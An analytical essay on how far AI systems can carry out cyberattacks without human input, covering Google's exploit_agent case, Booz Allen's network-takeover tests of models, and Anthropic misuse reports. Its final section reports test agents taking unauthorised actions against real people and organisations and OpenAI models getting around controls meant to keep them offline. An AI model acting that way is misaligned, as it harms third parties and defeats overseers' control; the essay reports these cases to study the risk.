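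Google's case from November 2026 is the strongest evidence that criminals can carry out one important stage of an attack without human approval. The system, called exploit_agent, compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security fix, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee called it the first example her team had identified of an attacker automating all of these steps to gain unauthorised access to organisations.

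However, the evidence doesn't cover a whole attack. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google found stolen data on the same server but didn't explicitly establish that one of the system's exploits was used to steal it. The server also held password-guessing scripts, which could have provided another way in. According to Help Net Security, a comment in one of the files called the system a "pilot", so the operator may still have been testing it.

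### Booz Allen's tests

Tests can show more directly what happens when nobody intervenes. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the US defence contractor Booz Allen gave each of 18 models control of a computer and had it attack a defended company network built for testing. The models issued one command at a time, without additional scaffolding. Booz Allen scored them from the network's records, so they got no credit for false claims. The models tried the attack both with a stolen employee credential and from outside without one.

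All but one of the models got into the network. Four reached full administrative control, and another four moved between machines but couldn't take over the network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached full control in every attempt when it started with a credential, and it was the only model to succeed from outside.

By late October, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the tests to 30 models. The new leader, Claude Opus 5, gained full control in every attempt, with and without a credential. Booz Allen says it repeated each test but does not say how many times, so it is hard to judge how reliable this result is. At the 95 percent confidence level, three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent, whereas 30 in 30 would put the rate above 90 percent.

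These results resolve the doubts raised in the safety report about long sequences, at least for the best models on this network. They also suggest that a weaker model that needs help to continue an attack may get some of that help from software instead of a person. Claude Sonnet 5 got no further than initial access on its own, but Booz Allen reports that Claude Sonnet with an attack harness, its term for scaffolding, rivalled Claude Mythos.

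But the tests leave out several decisions that people made in GTG-1002. Booz Allen chose the target and the goal, and in half of the test conditions it also provided the credential. The goal, administrative control, was easy to verify, so the models didn't have to judge which stolen documents mattered or whether a theft was worth the political risk. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and uses the results to argue for more investment in AI for attack and defence.

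### Autonomy and harm

In its September report, Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes". Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but how severe an attack is also depends on factors such as whom it hits and what the attackers take. In several of the most serious compromises in the report, a person directed every step.

An operator in GTG-20006 directed the group's AI as it took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. GTG-10007 used scheduled agents to collect public web pages, which required less human involvement but did far less obvious harm. Ranking the two operations by autonomy would therefore place the less severe one higher.

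Autonomy can still increase total harm by making more attacks worthwhile, even if each successful attack does no more damage than before. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance of earning a criminal $20,000, so it is worth $200 on average. If an operator's time costs $1,000 per target, the attack loses money. If agents reduce the cost to $50, it makes an average profit of $150, and the criminal has a reason to attack thousands of companies that were previously unprofitable to target.

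A company deciding how quickly it must respond to an intruder needs to know how long an attack can continue without human input. A government deciding which attacks to investigate first also needs to know what the attackers stole or damaged, regardless of how many commands a person typed.

### What misuse cases show about a system acting for itself

An attack can run without a person operating it and still have a human attacker. In every misuse case, a person wanted the attack and set it up. An AI system acting for itself would need its own goal and would have to get the resources and access itself.

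Misuse cases provide the most evidence about access. They show that models can find weaknesses, use stolen credentials and move through real networks. In Booz Allen's tests from outside the network, the best models could sometimes do this without starting with a password. A system acting for itself could use the same abilities.

The cases provide less evidence about resources. Symantec's captured agent, described by Infosecurity Magazine, had instructions to find other people's AI services and use them without paying. In principle, an AI system could obtain computing power this way. But people had designed the agent and given it about 74 tools, and Symantec's decoy didn't run them. Stolen access can also disappear quickly, so a system that relied on it would have to keep finding more. Help Net Security reports that a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests to AI models in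 about 24 hours before someone revoked the credentials.

Misuse cases provide almost no evidence of whether a model would choose to attack, because the operator supplies the goal. In GTG-1002, the operators had to overcome Claude's training against harmful work before it would take part.

Accidents during testing are more informative about goals. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 test runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, and that the most serious attempts failed. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they were trying to complete the cybersecurity challenge AISI had set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes its models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

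An AI system therefore doesn't need an ultimate goal of its own to attack a target nobody chose. It only has to treat the attack as a way to complete its task. But people supplied the task and the computers, and both organisations had reduced the models' safeguards for testing. AISI had also given its agents internet access, whereas OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them offline. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert, which would have been harder if the agents had run on computers it didn't control.

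The human share of the work in a misuse case could overstate or understate how much an AI system would lack if it attacked without people. People who choose targets, sell data or negotiate ransoms are serving human aims, and a system attacking only to gain computing power might need none of that work. But it would need to replace the people who built the scaffolding, paid for the model and repaired the system when it broke, and the published shares leave out most of their work.
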